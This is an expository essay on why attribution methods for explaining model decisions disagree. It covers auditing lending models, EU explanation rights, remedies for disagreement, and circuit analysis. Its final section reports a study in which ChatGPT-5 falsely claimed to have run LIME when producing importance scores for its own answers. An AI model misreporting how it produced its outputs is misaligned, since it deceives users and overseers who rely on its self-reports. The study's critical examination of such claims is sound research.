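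Part-time work is a proxy here, a feature that stands in for another. The model doesn't use sex, but it produces a ten-point gap between the sexes. A model that ignored part-time work and took ten points from every woman would produce the same gap, but its attributions would include a score for sex. Neither the attributions nor the gap can establish whether the lender is justified in counting part-time work. That depends on the law and on how well part-time work predicts repayment. Real data contain similar proxies, such as "husband" and "wife" in the Adult census records.

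In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) propose testing whether explanations are fair. Their condition is that people who are alike in every relevant feature should get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their protected group. The lender's model meets this condition if part-time work counts as relevant, because a man and a woman who both work part-time get the same integrated gradients scores. If only income counts as relevant, the model fails. The result therefore depends on which features someone decides are relevant before running the test.

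They also argue that post-hoc methods can't certify that a decision process is fair, because fairness depends on what would happen if a person's protected attribute were different. Observational data can't show that without assumptions about cause and effect. Direct tests have part of the same problem. An auditor can change the field for sex, but that doesn't show whether this applicant would work part-time if she were a man.

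### From one case to "never"

Changing one feature at a time can also miss a feature that the model uses, as occlusion did when either a bird's head or its wing was enough. Suppose the lender instead takes 20 points from anyone who is a woman, works part-time, or both. The same applicant still scores 50, and her score rises to 70 only when the auditor changes both her sex and her working hours.

Shapley values do better here. With a man who works full-time as the baseline, they give -10 to each feature, so an auditor would correctly conclude that sex can matter. An auditor who relies on direct tests should therefore change features together as well as one at a time.

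A single case also can't support a claim about all cases. If a model subtracts 15 points only from women under 25, changing the sex of a 40-year-old woman has no effect, and occlusion gives sex a score of zero for her. An auditor can look for such effects by repeating the test on many randomly chosen applicants. If sex affected the scores of 0.1% of applicants, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no change in 3,000 tests. An auditor who sees no change in that many tests can therefore be fairly confident that sex affects fewer than one applicant in a thousand, but among a million applicants, almost a thousand could still be affected.

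To justify "never", the auditor has to inspect the model and confirm that the protected feature can't affect the output. This is easy if the feature isn't among the inputs, but the model may still use proxies. The changed records can also be poor tests of the model, because one that lists someone as both female and a husband may be unlike anything in the training data.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

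A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. For example, a network might recognise a disease by the tag that one hospital puts on its X-rays. Engineers have used heatmaps to demonstrate such shortcuts, but usually when they already knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect.

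The researchers trained networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. For some networks, they altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag or a striped pattern, or by blurring the background. To check whether each network relied on such a shortcut, they applied it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the altered class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut. The study used this direct test to judge the explanations.

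To compare heatmaps, they used a measure of visual similarity on which they regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hospital tag on X-rays of hands:

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
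| Normal network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks on untagged images | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |

An auditor who suspects the tag and looks at tagged images will see it highlighted whether or not the network uses it, though somewhat less when it doesn't. On the dog pictures, the scores for normal networks reached 0.73 to 0.81. With the blurred background, the methods worked poorly even when the researchers knew about the shortcut.

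The last row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not reveal the problem. However, by their own definition, there is no warning when the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks are highly similar, and for three of the four methods the similarity was low. This difference would help an auditor only if the heatmaps of two normal networks were more alike, and retrained copies of the same network often have quite different heatmaps. The figures therefore support a weaker conclusion, that an auditor would have trouble recognising the difference as a warning.

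The study's experiment with people is better evidence on this point. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. Only some of them knew that there might be a shortcut. These are the median ratings for networks that relied on one:

| Explanation | Participants who did not know | Participants who knew |
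|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which measures reliance on concepts that the user names | 3 | 2 |

Only the participants who knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV rejected the defective networks. The other explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is neutral and might not stop anyone from using the network. Participants who saw influential training images also gave normal networks a 3, so they may have become more cautious about all networks.

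In a reply the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each shortcut, they used simple computer-generated shapes to train 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They used explanations from 140 of these networks to train the classifier to tell from a single explanation whether a network relied on the shortcut. They tested it on explanations from the other 60.

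With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and 99% to 100% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. On the second set, it was almost always right even for images without the shortcut from classes unrelated to it. Those heatmaps contained no obvious sign that a person could have used. Cardozo and colleagues also found that the earlier measure of similarity barely distinguished a perfect method from a useless one. It gave 0.991 when they compared ideal heatmaps from the two kinds of network and 0.996 when the heatmaps were pure noise.

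Their result shows that heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut that people overlook. It doesn't yet give auditors a way to find unknown shortcuts, because the classifier learned from many networks with the same shortcut, each labelled as spurious or normal. An auditor checking a single network for an unknown problem has no such collection. The 2026 experiment with watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs also gives reason for caution, because the watermark stood out in heatmaps whether or not it had been a clue in training.

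### Whether a model will work elsewhere

An explanation can look normal even when the model has learned nothing useful. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained one classifier on a breast cancer dataset, where it reached 96% accuracy, and another of the same kind on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, although testing the classifiers on new patients with correct labels would have distinguished them immediately.

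An attribution is more useful for deciding what to test than as evidence itself. If a network's scores show that it relies on the left of two thermometers, an engineer can check what happens when that thermometer fails. The test provides evidence only for the conditions the engineer thought to include. For example, a model that works well at three hospitals may still fail at a fourth with a different scanner.

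### When the explainer has a stake in the answer

The company that made the decision often chooses the explanation method, although the discussion so far has assumed that the auditor does. Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. Engineers debugging their own network are in a cooperative setting, because everyone wants the most informative explanation. A bank and an applicant it has refused are in an adversarial one, because the applicant might use the explanation to challenge the decision.

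The bank can benefit from its position without lying, because it chooses the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and often the baseline data, and several choices may be equally defensible. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear regression and a random forest gave the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions matched. For each person in the German Credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a model made of decision trees also worked for a logistic regression.

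In the first lending example, the refused applicant would have been approved if she had worked full-time or if she had earned €40,000. Both explanations are true, but only the first is likely to make her think of sex discrimination. People can also design explanations to mislead.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside auditor has little use for the company's explanations. To check that an explanation has anything to do with the model, the auditor must be able to submit cases and see the results. But an auditor who can do that can also test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates on a dataset she chooses, which they argue makes the explanations redundant.

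This argument is convincing for explanations the company supplies, but explanations can still be useful to an examiner who computes her own. A model with 100 input features has 4,950 pairs of features, and she can't test every combination of values. Attributions can help her decide where to start, and if she checks each lead with a test, a poor one only wastes some of her time. Bordt and colleagues partly allow for this when they say that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, and that what matters is who designs them.

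They also say that there is no correct explanation to compare the company's with. That goes slightly too far, because an examiner with full access to the model can at least detect an explanation that credits a feature the model can't use.

### How many cases does an outsider need?

People who can't submit their own test cases might instead pool the decisions and explanations they have received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many decisions and explanations they would need. In their framework, an explanation consists of a region around one person's case and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions there. The rule's error is the share of cases in the region where its decision differs from the model's. The auditor sets an acceptable error and wants to estimate the share of explanations whose error exceeds it.

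The auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with its decision and explanation. To check an explanation, the auditor needs other people's cases from the region it applies to, so the size of that region matters most. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the locality λ as the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation applies to. They prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

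For example, if each region contains one applicant in 100,000, a campaign group that collects 10,000 cases will find, on average, 0.1 other applicants in any given region. To find 20, it would need about two million cases.

Regions can be far smaller than that when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the middle sphere belongs to one class while the other two belong to the other. With *d* features, a linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or use a region that contains at most

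3^(1 - *d*)

of the data. With 20 features, as in the German Credit data, this is less than one case in a billion. A large region fails because the spheres curve, so a straight boundary can't separate them.

These results are worst cases. The first theorem shows that every auditing procedure fails on some model and some set of explanations, and real loan data don't lie on nested spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a procedure that works when the regions are large enough, and they accept that anchors can be audited on tables with few features. So their statement that groups of users can never audit explanations is broader than what they prove. SHAP falls outside the framework because its scores don't correspond to a region or rule, which makes it harder to check in this way.

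More generally, what an auditor can conclude depends on her access to the model. If she can choose the inputs, she can take one applicant's record, change a few fields slightly, and submit as many versions as she likes, instead of waiting for similar people to apply. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that auditing complex models requires a third party with more access, though they don't specify what kind.

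Passing such an audit would also not be enough to justify trust. A rule that matched the lender's decisions would include part-time work and not sex, but the gap between men and women would remain.

### What European law requires

Three European laws give people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can request |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
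| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, and a human review |

When Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, it was unclear whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since confirmed that it does, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The information Dun & Bradstreet then gave her suggested instead that her credit standing was very good.

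The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If the real assessment differed from the one the company had described to her, the company had to explain how it reached the real one. This comes close to requiring faithfulness, because a convincing account of some other procedure would not satisfy it. The Court also held that a company can't avoid the duty by pointing to its system's complexity.

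The Court did not say how accurate an explanation has to be, or whether a list of SHAP scores would be enough. It ruled that a complex formula alone is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. This kind of explanation can be checked more directly than an attribution. If a bank claims that an income of €40,000 would have led to approval, anyone with access to the model can check this by running it once with that income. To check that income accounted for 30% of a refusal, they would first need to know the attribution method and the baseline.

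The Austrian court that referred the case had also asked whether the person must receive enough information to verify the explanation. It feared that companies could otherwise give false information without consequences. Its expert had recommended disclosing the formula, the value assigned to each of the woman's characteristics, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. With those details, she could have recalculated her own score.

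The Court answered this question together with two others and did not separately grant a right to verify. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The information most useful for checking an explanation, such as the formula, may therefore go to the authority or court rather than to the person.

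Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system, which the GDPR right generally doesn't. It requires "clear and meaningful" explanations but does not mention accuracy. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The high-risk systems it covers include most that assess people's creditworthiness.

It is now less certain when people can start using this right. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 introduced fixed delays for high-risk systems, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The obligations for the systems that Article 86 covers now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, so one could argue that the right has applied since August 2026. Until a court decides, December 2027 is the safer date to plan for.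 According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028.

The Consumer Credit Directive provides the newest right in practice, since national laws implementing it have had to apply since 20 November 2026. It requires lenders to explain the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The explanation must be "clear and comprehensible", which concerns how well the consumer can understand it and is therefore closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A lender that gave a clear but false explanation would hardly be complying, but the directive sets no test that would detect this.

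Of the three, only the GDPR, as the Court interprets it, explicitly ties the explanation to what the system did. None sets a measure of faithfulness or names an acceptable method. On the technical side, *How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives requirements for explanations from several areas of European law and finds that current methods don't fully meet them, especially the requirement of correctness.

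### The case for keeping the duty to explain

If attributions are this unreliable and the law doesn't say how to check them, one might prefer to drop the duty to explain and rely on testing. Bordt and colleagues cite the legal scholars Edwards and Veale, who warn that a right to an explanation may create a "transparency fallacy", in which companies appear accountable but aren't. A bank that sends every refused applicant an automatically generated list of SHAP scores might be an example.

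But tests and explanations help different people. A regulator can use tests to find that a lender approves far fewer women than men. That finding doesn't help an applicant whom the lender refused because its records on her contain the wrong address or someone else's debt. She can't query the model, and she may not know which data it used. A list of those data would let her find the mistake, so the explanation wouldn't have to show correctly how much each item affected the decision.

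A company that has to explain a decision also commits itself to a statement that others can check. In the Austrian case, the woman could point out that the company's description of her credit standing contradicted the refusal, and this contradiction became part of the evidence.

The duty is most useful when someone can test the explanation. An applicant can understand a statement such as "with full-time work, your score would have been 70 instead of 50", and a regulator can easily verify it. The statement is incomplete, because an income of €40,000 would also have led to approval. But the applicant can learn from it that the lender counts part-time work against people, and a regulator who learns this can check how many of the people affected are women.

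## What can be done when explanations disagree?

Someone who can run the network on new inputs can often settle the practical question with a direct test. Researchers have also proposed ways to resolve the disagreement itself, either by computing or reporting explanations differently or by changing the network.

### Check that both methods explain the same thing

The cheapest remedy is to rule out disagreements that come from how the analyst set up the methods. Sarpong and Commey propose four steps:

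1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output, such as the same logit, and score the same kind of feature, such as pixels or patches.
2. Compare their baselines and how they treat missing features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with more samples or steps.
4. Report a disagreement only if the earlier steps don't account for it.

The third step is easy to skip. For the earlier network g = ReLU(x₁) - ReLU(x₁ - 1) + 0.5x₂ at (2, 1), the exact integrated gradients score for x₁ is 1. An estimate from three points (a third of the way along the path, two thirds, and the end) gives 0.67. An estimate from the end point alone gives 0, the same as gradient times input, and moves x₂ to the top of the ranking. Two users of integrated gradients may therefore get conflicting scores only because one of them used too few points.

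Sarpong and Commey's rule that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share their settings is too strict. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion give identical scores for any linear model, but three different sets of scores for ReLU(x₁ - x₂) at (2, 1). The settings are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the models. The disagreement shows that the second model isn't linear, which none of the three explanations shows by itself.

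They also offer a ten-item checklist for publications that includes the baseline, the random seeds and the known weaknesses of the method. A reader with this information could reproduce the scores and see what they measure, but would still have to decide which quantity to use.

### Find regions where the methods agree

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement as a guide to the model's structure. It divides the data into regions where features interact as little as possible, so that explanation methods that treat interactions differently give similar scores.

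One of their examples is the model 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₁ averages zero and x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or -1. When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, knowing only x₁ doesn't change the expected output, because the first term could be either 6 or -6, depending on x₂. If all the other features are already known, x₁ adds 6. Its Shapley value is 3, halfway between these two results. But among cases with x₂ = 1, the first term is 3x₁, and all three calculations give x₁ a score of 6.

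Splitting the data can also reduce disagreements about correlated features. In the same example, x₄ tends to be higher when x₃ is 1 than when it is -1. A method that infers missing features from the known ones therefore gives x₄ some credit for the information it provides about x₃, while a method that fills them in independently does not. Within a group where x₃ is always 1, x₄ provides no information about x₃, so the two methods agree.

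The software finds the regions by building a decision tree, choosing each split to reduce the disagreement as much as possible. Herbinger and colleagues tested this on an MLP that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from ten features describing the time and weather. They compared each feature's effect alone with its effect when all the other features were known. One split reduced the disagreement to 26% of its original size, two levels of splits to 10%, and three levels to 3%. In a tree-based model of the same data, an important split separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon.

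Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that effects that change gradually may require many regions, and they have applied the method only to tabular data. Dividing the data also changes what the scores mean, which is a more serious problem. Each score now measures a case against only the other cases in its region, so the scores and their disagreements tend to shrink as the region becomes more uniform. In the example above, the Shapley value of x₂ falls from 3 to 0 after the split because x₂ is the same for every case in the region.

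This could badly mislead an auditor. The lender in the earlier example deducts 20 points from anyone who is a woman, works part-time, or both. Splitting the applicants by sex removes the interaction. But if everyone earns the same, all the women have the same score, so every method agrees that neither sex nor part-time work contributed to a woman's result. The explanation omits the deduction unless it also reports the split and the difference between the two groups.

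### Report only what good models share

Splitting the data doesn't help when equally good models rely on different features. One response is to average the explanations of many retrained networks, but an average can rank two features even if the networks disagree about their order. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) keeps only the statements that are true of every model in the Rashomon set. It drops a feature unless its attribution has the same sign in all the models, and ranks one feature above another only if every model does. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

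One example uses five MLPs trained on data from a known formula, in which x₁ and x₂ have identical roles, x₃ has a separate effect, and x₄ has none. For a case where x₁ and x₂ were equal, the average SHAP scores were 3.90 for x₁, 4.65 for x₂, 2.23 for x₃ and -0.15 for x₄. The average ranks x₂ above x₁, although the two have identical roles in the formula. Four of the networks also ranked x₂ above x₁, but the second most accurate network ranked them the other way around. The partial order places x₁ and x₂ above x₃ without ranking them against each other, and it omits x₄ because the networks disagreed about the sign of its score.

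Requiring every model to agree on which of two features ranks higher avoids the contradictions that majority votes can produce. Suppose three models rank three features as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three models put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority results form a circle.

Laberge and colleagues also studied COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They trained models to imitate its scores and compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, whom COMPAS had scored 6, with a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences, whom it had scored 3. In the best model, both race and age contributed to the younger man's higher score. Among all the models with a loss within 2% of the best, some gave race the opposite sign, but age ranked first in all of them. An analyst who had seen only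 the best model might have been too confident that race contributed to the difference. Laberge and colleagues point out that the result doesn't settle how COMPAS works, because their models use seven features and COMPAS uses 137.

The main objection is that an explanation shared by all good models may not describe what the deciding model did. If one network refused a loan, the applicant needs to know what that network relied on, even if an equally accurate network would have relied on something else. Laberge and colleagues overlook a similar gap between shared scores and what models rely on in an experiment on income predictions. For one woman, sex had scores close to zero in all the models they considered, and they suggest that a company could use this in court to argue that none of its models relies on gender. But the result concerns one person, and the data also included proxies for sex,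 such as family relationship.

The approach is also harder to apply to neural networks. Laberge and colleagues can check the whole Rashomon set for some simpler kinds of model, and a large part of it for random forests, but for neural networks the set may be too large to estimate. Checking only a sample of networks is less reliable. If 1% of the good networks contradict a statement, five randomly chosen networks have a 95% chance of missing the contradiction, and it takes about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%.

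### Train the network to have matching explanations

Another option is to train the model so that its explanations agree more. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained MLPs on three tabular datasets with a penalty for low correlation between the gradient and integrated gradients attributions. A setting controls the penalty's weight relative to accuracy.

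On housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96% on new cases. Agreement also improved between methods that weren't part of the penalty, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On electricity data, the penalty lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and the MLPs stayed more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

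Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value to test whether the methods agreed only because their explanations had become useless. LIME put at least one of these features in its top five for 11.8% of the electricity cases with ordinary training and for 9.1% with the penalty. For SmoothGrad on the banking data, the rate fell much further, from 43.1% to less than 1%. This shows that the explanations still excluded irrelevant features, but not that they ranked the relevant ones correctly.

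The penalty also made the networks more linear. But when the researchers made networks more linear by penalising large weights, agreement hardly improved. This may be because the gradient and integrated gradients can rank features differently even in a linear model, as they do for 3x₁ + x₂ at (0.1, 1). If the weight of x₁ rises from 3 to 30, both methods rank x₁ first. The penalty may therefore make a network rely heavily on a few features, which would change the evidence behind its predictions as well as the explanations.

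Two methods can agree and both be wrong, because they can miss the same thing. For g at (2, 1), the gradient and gradient times input give the same scores, but both miss the contribution of x₁. LIME and SHAP can both give misleading explanations of a model that behaves differently on artificial inputs. Schwarzschild and colleagues themselves say that consensus doesn't by itself make a model more interpretable.

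Their method also can't explain a decision that an existing network has made, because training with the penalty produces a different network, which may make its decisions for different reasons.

### Build the explanation into the model

Srinivas argues that interpretability has to be a goal of training, because training on outputs alone leaves a network's gradients and internal features largely arbitrary. One well-known way to pursue that goal is to restrict the model to a sum of functions that each take a single feature. Laberge and colleagues point out that for these additive models, SHAP and a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines give identical scores if both use the whole dataset as background.

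This removes one source of method disagreement, but not model disagreement. Laberge and colleagues also applied their partial orders to additive models of house prices. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage lowered the predicted price in the best model but raised it in other models with nearly the same error. Additive models also can't represent interactions, so they would be a poor choice for photographs or language.

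*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more ambitious attempt, Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters developed by Guide Labs. The model has a layer of concepts just before the step that computes the logits, and each possible word's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and from an unlabelled remainder. In an invented example, a logit of 5 for "aspirin" might consist of 3 from "medicine", 1 from "pain" and 1 from the remainder. Because this last step is linear, the methods that measure contributions would all return these numbers with a baseline of zero. Users can also strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes.

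Steerling-8B also addresses the problem of how to represent a missing feature. During training, a special marker replaces some of the words, and the model learns to predict them. Hiding a word later to measure its importance therefore gives the model a kind of input it was trained on, unlike a grey patch in a photograph. This doesn't settle how to divide credit among the words, because the effect of hiding one can depend on which others are visible.

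To get the labels, the developers built software that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and then labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. The concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow as they trained larger models with more computing power. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models whose training took 2 to 16 times as much computation. These results make it harder to argue that interpretability must reduce performance more as models grow, but they come from the developers, and the model is small by current standards.

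The exact sum is also only a partial explanation. It shows how the concepts affect the word, but not how the network got from the input text to the concepts, and the concept layer contains only about 4% of the parameters. The sum can also be exact when the concept labels are wrong. If a concept labelled "medicine" actually responds to formal writing, a contribution of 3 from it would be correct but mislabelled. Some of each prediction also passes through the remainder, although Madsen and colleagues found that this share shrank with more training computation.

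### Look inside the network

Researchers can examine an existing network's internal calculation instead of scoring its inputs. They often look for a circuit, a small set of units and connections that reproduces a behaviour when the rest of the network is switched off. If each behaviour had only one circuit, finding it might settle which explanation is right.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied MLPs small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. The networks learned simple logical functions, such as one that outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. They found that multiple circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network's internal states.

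It is easy to build a network with multiple circuits that produce the same output. If a network calculates "both inputs are 1" in two separate places and outputs the larger result, either place is enough to produce that output. A circuit can also have two interpretations because we choose what its values mean. A unit that outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0 computes "or" if 1 means "true", but computes "and" if 0 means "true".

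Later work found the same problem in language models, so it is not limited to tiny networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little in common can be equally faithful to the same behaviour. The main reason is the number of possible circuits. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 connections from 100. If each set's contributions add up to one of a million distinguishable totals, an average of 17 million sets share each total. A network's answer also stays the same if the total changes slightly, so even more sets will produce it.

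*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a trade-off in how finely researchers divide the network. Circuits made of large components, such as whole layers, were similar across the examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks. The shared components mattered, since switching them off reduced accuracy more than switching off a random set of the same size, but they revealed little about how the model solved any particular task. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

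Researchers have also found evidence of stable structure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews research showing that models reuse parts of circuits for different tasks. For example, in the language model Gemma 2B, the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects is very similar in English and Spanish.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested language models from three families, checking every subset of the group of neurons that a typical study would report as responsible for an answer. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The problem is therefore worst for uncertain answers, which are often the ones people most want explained.

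The same study finds that examining a network's circuits still requires choosing a baseline, the value that counts as "absent." A researcher can switch off a neuron by setting it to zero or by replacing its value with one from another input. These two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons.

Findings that identify different circuits can all be correct, because each circuit may be sufficient to produce the answer. Similarly, a bird's head and its wing can each be enough for an image classifier to identify the bird. Finding one sufficient circuit therefore doesn't show that the network uses no other.

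### Ask the model to explain itself

A language model can also explain its own answer in words. This takes much less computation than calculating attributions, and the result is easy to read. However, the model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation is not guaranteed to match the calculation that produced the answer.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs' explanations of their own answers with post-hoc methods. The task was to decide whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B for an answer, an importance score for each part of the records, and a counterfactual.

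The scores were tested by removing the highest-scoring parts first and measuring how quickly performance fell. The counterfactuals were tested by making the suggested change to the records and checking whether the model's answer reversed. The table shows the results for explanations that treat each whole field, such as the price or the title, as one feature.

| Test | Models' own explanations | Post-hoc methods |
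|---|---|---|
| Performance as important fields disappear (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Counterfactuals that reversed the answer | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |

The comparison favours the post-hoc methods because they find important fields by altering the records, which is also how the test works. One of these methods, CERTA, builds its counterfactuals by copying values from another record until the answer changes, so its score of 100% is not surprising.

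The models' own results are informative even without the comparison. Roughly a fifth to a third of the counterfactuals were wrong about what the model would do. The importance scores also changed with the wording of the request. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning or gave worked examples, the rank correlation with the original scores was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Scores for whole fields often had almost no correlation with the combined scores for the words in them.

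Claude's scores were also much less faithful when its answer was wrong, unless the request included worked examples. Such explanations may therefore be least reliable when someone is trying to understand an error. The other two models showed little difference.

Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated the scores. Claude described a rule of thumb and said it had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formula, but in several responses it called its numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama gave many incompatible accounts. These answers are weak evidence about what the models did, because they are self-explanations too. But LIME requires running the model on many altered inputs, which a model can't do while writing a single reply, so ChatGPT-5's claim was almost certainly false.

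Self-explanations can still help in choosing which features to test. Teofili and colleagues' method, Ellmer, asks a model for its explanation in three ways, keeps the features that come up most often, and tests only those with a post-hoc method. Its explanations were nearly as faithful as those from the full post-hoc methods and took as little as a tenth of the computation.
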